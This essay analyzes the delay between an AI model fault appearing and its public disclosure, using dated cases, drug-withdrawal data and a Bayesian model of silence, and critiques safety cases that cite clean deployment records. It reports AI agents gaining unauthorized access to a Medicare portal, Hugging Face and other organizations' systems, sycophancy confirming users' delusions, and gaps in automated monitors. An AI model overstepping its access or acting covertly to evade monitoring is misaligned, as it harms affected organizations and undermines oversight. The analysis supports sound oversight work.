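The best-known use of a 90-day disclosure period for a language model began in July 2023. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how an odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT print text it had memorized in training. For about $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained personal information. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

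If the first version of ChatGPT, launched on November 30, 2022, already had the flaw, the public learned of it 363 days after release. The agreed 90-day wait would account for about a quarter of that time. The rest passed before the researchers found the flaw or while they were preparing to report it.

The wait also achieved less than it would have for ordinary software. A software company can often remove a flaw by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI could block the prompt that the researchers had used, but the memorized text was still in the model weights, and another prompt might bring it out. Removing the text would have meant changing the model itself. A waiting period that ends only when the developer has fixed the problem could therefore last until the model is retired.

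*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending coordinated disclosure to all AI flaws, including biased or unsafe behavior that no security team would call a vulnerability. Researchers would file a standard report giving the system's version, when the flaw appeared and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programs and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. A central body would pass each report to every developer and organization the flaw might affect.

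Each part of the proposal would shorten a different stage. A standard report would be harder for a developer to dismiss as anecdote and would give engineers what they need to reproduce the behavior. Legal protection would encourage reports from researchers who might otherwise stay silent, since testing a model for harmful behavior can break its terms of service. Models often share training data and methods, so a prompt that works against one may work against several. Without the central body, a researcher may tell only one developer, leaving the other models exposed. But informing more companies also increases the chance that one asks for extra time or that someone leaks the flaw.

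Existing security programs don't fill this gap. Under its policy on assigning public identifiers to vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to send a first reply within three business days, but the policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behavior, which researchers are supposed to report through separate channels. That target wouldn't apply to a user's report that an assistant falsely claimed to have checked a spreadsheet.

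### Whether the developer should wait

The usual argument for waiting is that publication may help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw. This is a good argument when a flaw needs a special prompt that few people would try, because users who are unlikely to encounter it by accident lose little by not knowing. The main risk is that an attacker finds the flaw independently. A 0.1% daily chance of that becomes about 9% over 90 days, but a 1% daily chance becomes about 60%, so a 90-day wait would then provide much less protection than it seems to.

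Those chances have probably risen. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed that the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. If this is roughly right, publishing before a repair has become more dangerous. But a long wait has become riskier too, if attackers can now find the flaw with the same tools. Both points favor a faster repair and a shorter waiting period, where a repair is possible.

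The argument for delaying disclosure is much weaker when the behavior harms ordinary users without any attacker. Suppose an assistant gives 100 people a day the wrong dose of a medicine, and a public warning would lead half of them to check. If the warning came 43 days late, as long as the public waited after OpenAI documented the Medicare access, 2,150 people who would have checked would not have been warned. A developer can often restore the previous version within a day, which leaves little for an attacker to exploit. If it can't, it can usually still warn people about the symptom and withhold the prompt that triggers it.

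A developer may also want to be sure of its facts before disclosing a fault. Early accounts are often wrong about the cause, and a false alarm can send users away from a sound product. Boris Cherny's first explanation of Claude Code's decline, for example, left out a bug that was active at the time. But these risks are mainly a reason to label an early notice as provisional. A developer can tell people that answers of a certain kind are unreliable, and that it is investigating, before it has a full explanation.

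In the Medicare case, the arguments for waiting apply to only some of the delay. Until the agency took the portal offline on September 15, a public announcement could have drawn attackers to it. That was no reason to leave the agency uninformed for the four weeks after August 12, while it was running a vulnerable portal. OpenAI's need to validate the facts better explains some of that time, though the agency confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email. After September 15 the risk to the portal was largely gone, and the remaining nine days went mostly to checking logs, briefing ministers and planning the announcement.

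## Dated cases compared stage by stage

The Medicare access went unnoticed for weeks, while the goblins were noticed but went unexplained for months. Nine cases have enough dates to compare how common each kind of delay is. Some involved several faults, so each row of the table follows only one. In those cases, the table follows the changed behavior of the June version for GPT-4 in 2023, the routing error for Claude in 2025, and the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning for Claude Code in 2026.

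E marks an exact date, A an approximate one and U an unknown one. A date by which an event must have happened counts as approximate. The days column gives four intervals in order: release to first instance, first instance to notice, notice to attribution, and attribution to disclosure.

| Case | Release or change | First known instance | First known notice | Attribution | Disclosure | Days in each interval | Longest interval |
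|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | U (Indian test began in late 2020) | By November 23, 2022 (A) | November 23, 2022 (E) | U | U | ? / ? / 89 or more / ? | Unclear |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | June 13, 2023 (A) | June 13 (A) | July 9 (A) | July 13–20 (A) | Same day as attribution (A) | 0 / 26 / 4–11 / 0 | Noticing |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 (E) | April 24 (A) | Before release (U) | April 27 (E) | May 2 (E) | 0 / below 0 / over 3 / 5 | Probably attribution |
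| Delusions among ChatGPT users | U | U | March 2025 (A) | August 4 (A) | August 4 (E) | ? / ? / 126–156 / 0 | Probably attribution |
| Claude in 2025 | August 5, 2025 (E) | August 5 (A) | August 5–10 (A) | September 4 (A) | September 17 (E) | 0 / 0–5 / 25–30 / 13 | Attribution |
| Goblins | November 12, 2025 (A) | November 12 (A) | November 12–30 (A) | March 5 – April 28, 2026 (A) | April 29, 2026 (E) | 0 / 0–18 / 95–167 / 1–55 | Attribution |
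| Claude Code in 2026 | March 26, 2026 (E) | March 26 (A) | By April 2 (A) | April 10 (A) | April 23 (E) | 0 / 0–7 / 8–15 / 13 | Attribution or disclosure |
| Medicare portal | None (internal test) | June 19, 2026 (E) | August 12 (A) | August 12 (A) | September 24 (E) | – / 54 / 0 / 43 | Noticing |
| Hugging Face | None (internal test) | July 11, 2026 (E) | July 11–16 (A) | July 20 (E) | July 21–31 (A) | – / 0–5 / 4–9 / 1–11 | Attribution or disclosure |

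The Claude row for 2025 shows how the intervals follow from the dates. The routing error began on August 5 and affected enough requests that the first bad answer almost certainly came the same day. Anthropic dates the first complaints only to "early August". If that means August 10 at the latest, noticing took 0 to 5 days. Engineers deployed the fix on September 4 and must have known the cause by then, which leaves 25 to 30 days for attribution. Anthropic published its account on September 17, 13 days after the fix and 43 days after the error began.

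For the Claude Code bug, 15 days passed between the change on March 26 and the fix on April 10. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, so attribution took at least 8 of those days and noticing took at most 7. Disclosure took another 13 days. Attribution was the longest stage, at 14 days, if a user first noticed the problem on March 27, but it took 9 days, less than disclosure, if nobody noticed until April 1.

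Six of the nine disclosure dates are exact, but only one date of first notice is exact, so the boundary between noticing and attribution is the least certain part of the comparison.

### Whether attribution usually takes longest

Attribution was clearly the longest stage in two of the nine cases and probably in two more. Noticing was longest in two. In another two, the longest stage could be either attribution or disclosure, and Sydney's dates are too incomplete to tell. Attribution was therefore the longest stage most often, but four cases out of nine are too few to say that it usually is, though the true number could be as high as seven.

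One new date would change several of these results. OpenAI doesn't give the date when its testers said the GPT-4o update felt off. If they said so more than two days before the launch, attribution took longer than the five days to disclosure. They probably did, because the company weighed their remarks against the A/B test before deciding to launch.

In the delusions case, the longest stage depends on which release introduced the fault. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. If the late-March 2025 update was responsible, attribution was by far the longest stage. If the model had confirmed users' delusions since its launch, about ten months passed before the emails to Sam Altman, and most of the delay came before noticing. OpenAI also allows that the goblin habit may have begun well before GPT-5.1, in which case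 noticing may have been the longest stage.

The two findings that noticing took longest also depend on uncertain dates. Some users were complaining about GPT-4 well before July 9, 2023. If one of them had recognized the June version's new behavior before the end of June, attribution would be the longest stage there too. In the Medicare case, August 12 is only the latest possible date of noticing. If OpenAI's staff found the access before August 7 and immediately knew that their agent was responsible, disclosure took longer than noticing.

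Attribution stands out more clearly as the longest stage in total days than in number of cases. Without Sydney, the shortest possible attribution times in the table total 265 days, compared with 115 for the longest known noticing times and 140 for the longest disclosure times. But 221 of the 265 days come from the goblin and delusion cases, in which OpenAI was slow to find or acknowledge a cause.

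### Behavior on users' screens and actions that nobody watches

In all seven cases involving chatbots and Claude Code, users could see the text or edits that the model produced. Where the release date and the date somebody noticed the problem are both known, the gap was at most 26 days. Attribution took longer because the complaints were vague and several explanations fitted them.

In the case of the Medicare access, by contrast, noticing was the longest stage, at 54 days. No user was watching the agent, and the agency that ran the portal didn't detect it. Once OpenAI's staff looked at the records of the run, they could see which system had acted. They may have needed until their email of September 10 to confirm the details, which would make attribution 29 days and disclosure 14. OpenAI apparently also took longer to notice an unauthorized file upload from October 2025 than to disclose it.

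Agents' actions don't always go unnoticed for long. Hugging Face, the victim in one of the two incidents, knew of the attack within five days of its start. The incidents differed in whether anyone outside OpenAI detected the agents' activity. The table has only two agent cases, both from internal tests, so it would be premature to conclude that noticing takes up most of the delay for agents in ordinary use.

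### If only the developer's notice counts

Counting from the developer's first notice, rather than from any user's, moves the time between the two from attribution to noticing.

| Longest interval | Cases, counting notice by anyone | Cases, counting notice by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4 | 3 |
| Noticing | 2 | 4 |
| Attribution or disclosure | 2 | 1 |
| Noticing or disclosure | 0 | 1 |
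| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

The clearest change is in Claude's routing error, where noticing becomes the longest stage. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, 16 to 26 days after the error began. Engineers then found the cause in 4 to 14 days, and disclosure still took 13 days.

The Sydney case moves tentatively from "unclear" to "noticing". Microsoft's executives seem to have learned of the complaint 89 days after it appeared on the company's own forum, and nobody has published a date for finding the cause. Matsakis quotes a puzzled reply from a support representative. If that reply counts as notice by Microsoft, the 89 days belong to attribution instead. A sensible test is whether the person who saw the report could have started an investigation, and the representative probably couldn't.

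In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI may not have suspected its agents until it concluded on July 20 that they were responsible. Noticing would then have taken nine days and attribution no time. The GPT-4o and goblin results stay the same because people testing or working on the models were among the first to notice. The delusions result also stays the same because users wrote directly to the chief executive.

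Where the count starts affects which remedy looks most useful. In the 2025 Claude case, counting from the first user complaint suggests that engineers were slow to find the bug. Counting from the start of the investigation suggests that they were fairly quick, and that Anthropic could have saved more time by recognizing the complaints earlier.

### How the selection of cases affects the result

Most of the biases in this comparison exaggerate how long attribution takes relative to the other stages. The nine cases are included because they have good records, and a company is more likely to publish a long technical account when the cause was hard to find. A fault that engineers trace in an afternoon may get one line in the release notes. Six of the cases concern OpenAI, two Anthropic and one Microsoft, so the result partly reflects how OpenAI investigates and publishes. Even if the nine were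 a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for four out of nine would run from 14% to 79%.

Problems that nobody has disclosed are missing from this comparison. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each filter passed half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to pass.

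The problems missing from the table probably affect the noticing times more than the attribution times. People complain about a behavior they notice but cannot explain, as they did with GPT-4's "laziness", but a behavior that nobody notices leaves no public evidence. The table probably also understates the time to disclosure, because it can't include problems that a company understands but never publishes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that existing incident databases contain only what people have publicly reported or volunteered.

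Truncation also biases the recent cases. By December 2026, a problem that began in June 2026 can be public only if its delay was less than about six months. Suppose half of all problems take 30 days to become public and half take 300, and they begin evenly over one year. At the end of the year, 92% of the quick ones are public but only 18% of the slow ones. The average delay among the public cases is 74 days, although the true average is 165. Truncation therefore makes recent problems seem to become public sooner than older ones, even if nothing has improved. It especially understates the time taken to notice problems if many of the longest delays involve behavior that nobody was monitoring.

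Researchers who count incidents have ways to reduce this bias. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves a three-month buffer before the date of analysis so that late reports can arrive. The delay in the goblin case would have exceeded that buffer by more than two months. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, instead estimate how many recent incidents are still missing, and multiply the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by up to five. But they base this estimate on incidents already in the database, so it can't account for kinds of delay that have not yet ended.

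Companies also choose which dates to publish, and they often give the exact day of a fix or an announcement but only a rough date for the first suspicion. When a company doesn't say when its staff reached a conclusion, the date of its public statement has to serve as the attribution date, which makes attribution look longer and disclosure shorter. In the delusions case, if OpenAI's staff had already attributed the problem to the model by the internal presentation of June 2025, attribution took 62 to 121 days and disclosure 35 to 64. Attribution would still almost certainly be longer than disclosure, but by much less. A company can also make attribution look shorter by leaving out an early internal warning.

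People identify the first instance of a problem by looking back and tend to date it too late, which makes the noticing stage look too short. They are more likely to date the first notice too early, because every large service receives background complaints. Once engineers know that a fault began on August 5, they can nearly always find a complaint from that week that seems to fit. Some of the early complaints about Claude in 2025 may have had nothing to do with the routing error, which then affected fewer than one request in 100. Treating an unrelated complaint as the first notice makes the noticing stage look shorter and the attribution stage look longer.

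### Withdrawn medicines

Drug safety has a much larger set of dated cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that regulators or manufacturers removed from the market, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, the researchers looked for the year of launch, the first published report of the harm, and the first withdrawal in any country.

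| Interval | Median for all 462 medicines (middle half) | Median for the 286 launched after 1960 (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

As with the outbreak figures, the medians of the separate intervals don't add up to the median total.

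The first interval combines occurrence and noticing, and the second roughly covers attribution and then the decision to act. Disclosure is not a separate stage because the first report was already public. The typical medicine was on the market somewhat longer before the first published report of harm than after it. This is the opposite of the main count for the nine AI cases, though the ranges for medicines overlap heavily.

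The boundary between the two intervals is also uncertain here. Onakpoya and colleagues used the earliest report they could find, following references back to older ones, which tends to shorten the first interval. But a doctor may have suspected the drug long before a journal published anything, so the first interval may overstate the time to noticing. They had no data on the delay between a reaction and its first published report, but they doubt that this affected their results much.

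A withdrawal also doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal came from case reports. Regulators often disagreed, and 179 of the 462 medicines left the market in only one country. The six-year median therefore measures the time until someone acted, which may be before or after the cause was well established.

First reports came sooner for newer medicines, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute mainly to better surveillance. Truncation could produce the same pattern, because a medicine launched in 2003 can appear in the data only if someone reported the harm and a withdrawal followed within about ten years. Truncation should also have shortened the time from first report to withdrawal, but that interval did not shrink consistently among medicines launched after 1960. This suggests that faster reporting did not by itself lead to faster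 action.

The medicines are also a selected group. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that US regulators approved between 1950 and 2011 later left the market, and the data exclude harms that led only to a new warning label. The absolute times are also a poor guide to AI, since some drug reactions take years to develop and a popular chatbot may reach millions of people on its first day. That difference in scale could explain why noticing takes up a smaller share of the delay in the AI cases. But the AI cases may overstate the share spent on attribution because investigators wrote so many of the accounts.

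### What incident databases measure

Two public collections contain many more AI cases, but neither records all the dates needed to repeat this comparison. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles and other documents, which editors group by incident. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database has fields for the date of the incident, the publication date of each report and the date of submission. The first two dates give the time from occurrence to publication. That interval doesn't show when the system came out, when someone first noticed the harm or when anyone established the cause.

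Abraham and colleagues found that this delay had a mean of 170 days across 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the mean. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days. Delays for deepfake incidents before 2019 were often several years.

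These figures can't be used to estimate how long it takes to discover problems in language models. A crash is visible immediately, and a deepfake often becomes an incident because it is already circulating publicly. The study also excluded delays of more than five years as invalid, which removes some of the cases that matter most here. Truncation may explain part of the apparent improvement for deepfakes, since an incident from 2023 that takes four years to surface isn't in the data yet.

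Mengesha and colleagues point out that newspapers often return to an incident months or years later in an analysis or trend story. If every article counts, these later articles lengthen the average delay even when the first report came the next day. Recorded dates can also be wrong. Abraham and colleagues' paper gives two dates for the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 in one passage and January 2023 in another, which is enough to change that incident's delay by about nine months.

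Press-based data can miss many incidents that appear in official records. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, they reported up to 22 collisions in a month, while the press-based AI Incident Database never had more than four autonomous vehicle incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from which collisions the press covered, rather than how late it covered them.

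The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs the other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which it describes as scanning 150,000 news sources in real time. Language models then sort groups of articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor can follow press attention closely, but a news story may appear long after the behavior it describes. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data to track how coverage shifts among 14 themes, not how long each problem took to surface.

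The monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so it can record later coverage of the same incident as a separate event. Anthropic's notice about its bugs on September 9 and its full account on September 17 could appear as two events. Someone using the monitor to measure attribution would first have to find both entries and recognize that they described the same bugs.

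## Calculating the whole delay and what silence shows

No incident database records enough dates to measure the whole delay for a typical problem, but adding up the stages gives an estimate. Suppose a service gives *N* responses a day, a share *p* of them show the behavior, and people recognize and report a share *q* of those. Reports then arrive at a rate of *Npq* a day. If the developer starts looking for the cause after the *k*-th report, the search begins after *k*/(*Npq*) days on average. If finding the cause takes another *a* days on average and publishing it another *d*, the mean discovery delay is *k*/(*Npq*) + *a* + *d*.

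In both examples, a service produces 10 million responses a day and the behavior appears in one response in a million, or ten times a day. In the first, people recognize one instance in 1,000, so the first report comes after 100 days on average, and that single transcript is enough to start an investigation. In the second, people recognize one instance in ten, but the complaints are vague and the developer acts only after 30 of them, which takes 30 days. If a is 20 days and d is 10, the total is 130 days in the first example and 60 in the second.

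| Stage | Hard to recognize, one report needed | Easy to recognize, 30 reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first instance | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| First instance to notice | 99.9 days | 0.9 days |
| Notice to attribution | 20 days | 49 days |
| Attribution to disclosure | 10 days | 10 days |
| Whole delay | 130 days | 60 days |

In the second example, the wait for the other 29 reports counts as attribution because someone has already noticed the problem. The wait is also more predictable in that example. Nine times in ten, 30 reports will take between 22 and 40 days to arrive, while a single report at the slower rate will take between 5 and 300 days.

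### The effect of more users

Doubling the number of users doubles N and halves the wait for reports, but a and d stay the same. In a large service, most of the delay therefore comes after the reports have arrived.

| Responses a day | Whole delay, first example | Share due to a and d | Whole delay, second example | Share due to a and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,030 days | 3% | 330 days | 9% |
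| 10 million | 130 days | 23% | 60 days | 50% |
| 20 million | 80 days | 38% | 45 days | 67% |
| 100 million | 40 days | 75% | 33 days | 91% |
| 2.5 billion | 30 days | 99% | 30 days | over 99% |

This assumes that k doesn't grow with the service, which is not obvious, because a service with twice as many users also gets twice as many background complaints. If those complaints are independent, doubling their number increases their random variation by only about 40%, and the number of extra reports needed to stand out stays the same. If most of the variation comes from outages and news stories that affect everyone, the variation doubles too. The extra complaints are then no easier to see than before, and the developer gains nothing from its size unless it sorts complaints by subject.

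A shorter delay also doesn't mean less harm. The behavior occurs k/q times on average before the k-th report, however large the service is, and then Np times a day until disclosure. In the first example, that adds up to 1,300 instances. With twice as many users, the delay falls from 130 days to 80, but the number of instances rises to 1,600. At 2.5 billion responses a day, there are about 76,000 instances, nearly all of them after the first report, so large services have the most to gain from faster investigation.

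### Problems that never become public

The formula gives the delay for problems that reach disclosure, but a problem can stall at any stage before that. Suppose someone eventually notices 90% of problems of some kind, and the developer finds the cause of 70% of those and publishes 80% of the ones it understands. The probability s that such a problem is ever disclosed is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

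Let F(t) be the share of eventual disclosures that have happened by day t. If the behavior exists, the chance that the public has heard about it by then is sF(t), and the chance of silence is 1 − sF(t).

In the first example, F stays at zero for 30 days because even a problem reported on the day of release would still be under investigation or awaiting publication, so a month of silence is no evidence at all. F then rises gradually, reaching 0.6 on about day 122. In the second example, F rises abruptly, from almost zero on day 45 to about a half on day 60 and 99% on day 75. A developer who reviewed the record on day 45 would therefore learn practically nothing, but by waiting another month could learn nearly all that silence can show.

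### What a quiet period shows

Suppose that before release there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain problem. With s at 0.5 and F at 0.6, the chance of silence if the problem exists is 70%. If it doesn't exist, silence is certain, leaving aside false public alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem exists after a silent period is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.149,

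or about 15%. Someone who assumed that any problem would become public instantly would set both s and F to 1 and conclude that the probability was zero.

Waiting longer lowers the probability only to 11%, even when F reaches 1, because half of such problems never become public. For the same reason, silence in this example is never enough to reject the hypothesis that the problem exists. Researchers normally reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, but with s at 0.5 the chance of silence never drops below 50%. It could drop below 5% only if s were above 0.95.

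Silence is also stronger evidence against some problems than others. Suppose the 20% is split equally between an obvious kind of problem, which would have had a 95% chance of becoming public by now, and a subtle kind, which would have had a 5% chance. After a quiet period, the probability of the obvious kind falls from 10% to 0.6%, but that of the subtle kind rises slightly, to 10.6%, because the obvious kind's fall makes the remaining possibilities a little more likely.

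### Quiet records in other kinds of engineering

Engineers call it a proven-in-use argument when someone claims that a system is safe because it has worked well so far. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives the hypothetical example of someone making this argument for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, on June 2, 1985, the day before its first accident. The 11 machines had by then run for perhaps 10 machine-years without a known incident. The usual rule for a record with no failures is to divide 3 by the amount of experience, so this record was still compatible with 0.3 accidents per machine per year, or about three a year across all the machines.

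More recent methods combine such a record with a prior probability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that a full Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the parts they can defend. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that some standard priors meant to express ignorance can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent. The published theorems it builds on assume independent trials and a constant mix of uses, and neither assumption is likely to hold for a chatbot.

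These methods were designed mostly for systems such as nuclear protection equipment, where any failure is assumed to have significant consequences and would be hard to miss. People can easily overlook a language model's failures, so the calculation has to count only the responses in which someone would have noticed a failure. A billion responses without a reported failure would limit p to 3 in a billion if people recognized and reported every failure. If they recognized and reported only one in 1,000, the limit would be 3 in a million, and a service with 10 million responses a day could be producing 30 failures daily.

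Fixing a problem doesn't necessarily justify starting a new record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on software that fails during a reliability test. They showed that fixing the fault and restarting the test from zero is less conservative than keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assuming that the fix has not changed the software's reliability.

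### What published AI safety arguments assume about delay

The most detailed published arguments of this kind come from Anthropic. The company wrote its first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, so that the analysis would also apply to later models, so it left out most evidence from after the model's release (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, relies on such evidence more directly. It argues that earlier models were used so widely that if any had consistently pursued harmful goals, the company would probably have seen warning signs. The company had seen none, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability.

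The argument contains no figure for how long a warning sign takes to appear. The closest thing to one is a statement in an appendix that Anthropic expects to learn about "a significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents from the users affected, even in settings it doesn't monitor. If that fraction is 30% and five independent incidents have happened, the company has an 83% chance of hearing about at least one. If only one has happened, the chance is 30%. Both figures are incomplete without a date by which the report would have arrived.

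Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness in the same report, which is that a clean record would not be enough if a model might act only in ways that "remain unnoticed over many months". It considers this very unlikely for current models because it would expect less careful failures to have appeared first. That is a reasonable answer for a model that is deliberately hiding something, since hiding takes skill, but it is weaker for behavior that goes unnoticed because nobody recognizes it, as happened with calculator hacking.

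The report also points out that the lesser problems found in deployment had generally shown up in testing before release. This is weaker evidence that the tests catch most problems than it would be if those found in deployment were a random sample of all problems. Obvious problems are easy for both testers and users to find, and a problem that both missed can't appear in the comparison.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the argument from experience with earlier models but gives it less weight because the jump in capability was larger than earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)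 still lists experience with earlier models among its claims, and the first limitation it lists is that models may be better at covert action than the company believes.

Outside reviewers have used the same kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without it being obvious in the pilot report's tests, but judged this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models. It recommended tracking incidents.

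The wider literature has given this question little attention. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reviewed work on alignment safety cases and found that it rarely or insufficiently treats a safety case as something to maintain throughout a system's life.

### Why a developer's own record is stronger

A developer knows about problems it has yet to publish or will never publish, and about reports that nobody has explained. The table uses the first example on day 122, with the same 20% prior and the stage probabilities above.

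| What has been quiet | Chance of this if the behavior exists | Revised probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| No public disclosure | 70% | 15% |
| No case that the developer has confirmed | 60% | 13% |
| No report of the behavior, even an unconfirmed one | 37% | 8% |
| No match in a log search with a 95% chance of finding it | 5% | 1% |

Removing the disclosure stage makes little difference here. Counting unresolved reports and searching the logs help more. A large service will usually have some reports that fit, though, so in practice the developer has to show that it investigated them.

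Logs that nobody has searched are not evidence that a problem did or did not occur. Anthropic began a review of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 only because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, involving six runs in total (Willison, 2026). A person reading a random 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of those six.

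That search missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

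Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, so other incidents might look different.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi asks whether, if the company noticed the incidents only after an event at a competitor, it can be sure it would notice the misbehavior its safety argument assumes it would see. The objection is strongest for the months before July. The later search covered far more than most developers have described checking, but it targeted internet access and would not have found a different kind of problem.

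Routine monitoring has a similar gap between what a system flags and what a person sees. In February, Anthropic had an automated supervisor checking at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for most employees. It caught 91% of subtle attacks in one synthetic test. If every flag counted as notice, q would be about 9%. But the supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If only a full reading counted, and the 20 were chosen at random, q would be about 1 in 5,500. A behavior that occurs ten times a week would take about a week to notice at 9% and more than ten years at 1 in 5,500. The true q is probably well above 1 in 5,500 because the researcher also read the summaries, but the company had not tested the filter or its follow-up investigations.

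Monitoring also provides evidence only for the time it was running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anyone assessing the safeguards during those 11 months would have been wrong to assume they were working everywhere.

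Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR based its review of the August report solely on the internal version. The reviewers could judge the report's reasoning, but not how thoroughly anyone had searched the logs behind it. They expect different terms for future reviews.

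### Why a predecessor's record is incomplete

When a developer cites an older model's clean record in support of a new one, some of the older model's problems may not have been disclosed yet. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and nobody found it until August. By then, Anthropic had published its February report on that model and the April update on Mythos Preview, which cited the lack of warning signs from earlier models. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so the incident doesn't necessarily contradict either document's conclusion, but it was missing from the record that both relied on.

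The record may never be complete, because users move to the new model and stop reporting problems with the old one. If the new model has the same problem, its users may eventually report it. Otherwise, the developer may never learn that its training process can produce such a problem.

Even a complete record would only partly show whether a new model has a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the old model has a hidden problem, an 80% chance that the new model would inherit it, and a 10% chance that the new training introduces a problem of its own. The new model then has a 24% chance of having a problem. If a quiet period lowers the old model's chance from 20% to 15%, the new model's chance falls only from 24% to 21%.

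A change in use can make the old record irrelevant. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* gives the example of a software component assumed to have worked without error in all 116 missions of the Ariane 4 rocket. The same software failed on the first flight of Ariane 5, which flew differently. Similarly, a model's year of answering questions safely may not show that its successor will be safe when customers start using it as an agent.

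### What a safety case should state

Anyone who bases a safety case on months of use without reported problems should first name the behavior they claim would have surfaced. "No serious problems" is too vague, because each problem has its own p and q. They should then give the following quantities, using ranges where the evidence is poor.

| Quantity | What the developer should report | Where it could come from |
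|---|---|---|
| N | Responses from this version in settings where the behavior could occur | Deployment logs |
| p | The lowest rate that would still matter | The harm that each instance could do |
| q | The share of instances that users and monitors would each recognize | Planted examples for monitors; follow-up of known cases for users |
| k, a and d | The reports needed to start an investigation, and the time to explain and publish | The developer's own past cases, including unpublished ones |
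| s | The share of such problems that ever reach the record cited | Past cases, with allowance for those nobody found |
| Prior probability | The chance of the problem before release, with reasons | Tests and experience with similar models |

The hardest of these to estimate is s, since a developer can't count the problems it never found. The developer can still show how the conclusion changes with s. With a 20% prior and F at 0.6, the revised probability is 10% if s is 0.9 and 19% if s is 0.1. A longer quiet period won't resolve this difference.

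### Where the model goes wrong

The average delay is the sum of the average stages even if the stages are linked, but F(t) depends on how they are linked. Suppose noticing and attribution each take either 10 or 100 days, with equal probability. If they are independent, 75% of problems are attributed within 150 days and the rest take 200. If problems that are slow to notice are always slow to attribute, only 50% are attributed within 150 days. The average is 110 days in both cases, but silence on day 150 is much weaker evidence that there is no problem in the second. Such a link is plausible, since a subtle behavior tends to produce vague complaints.

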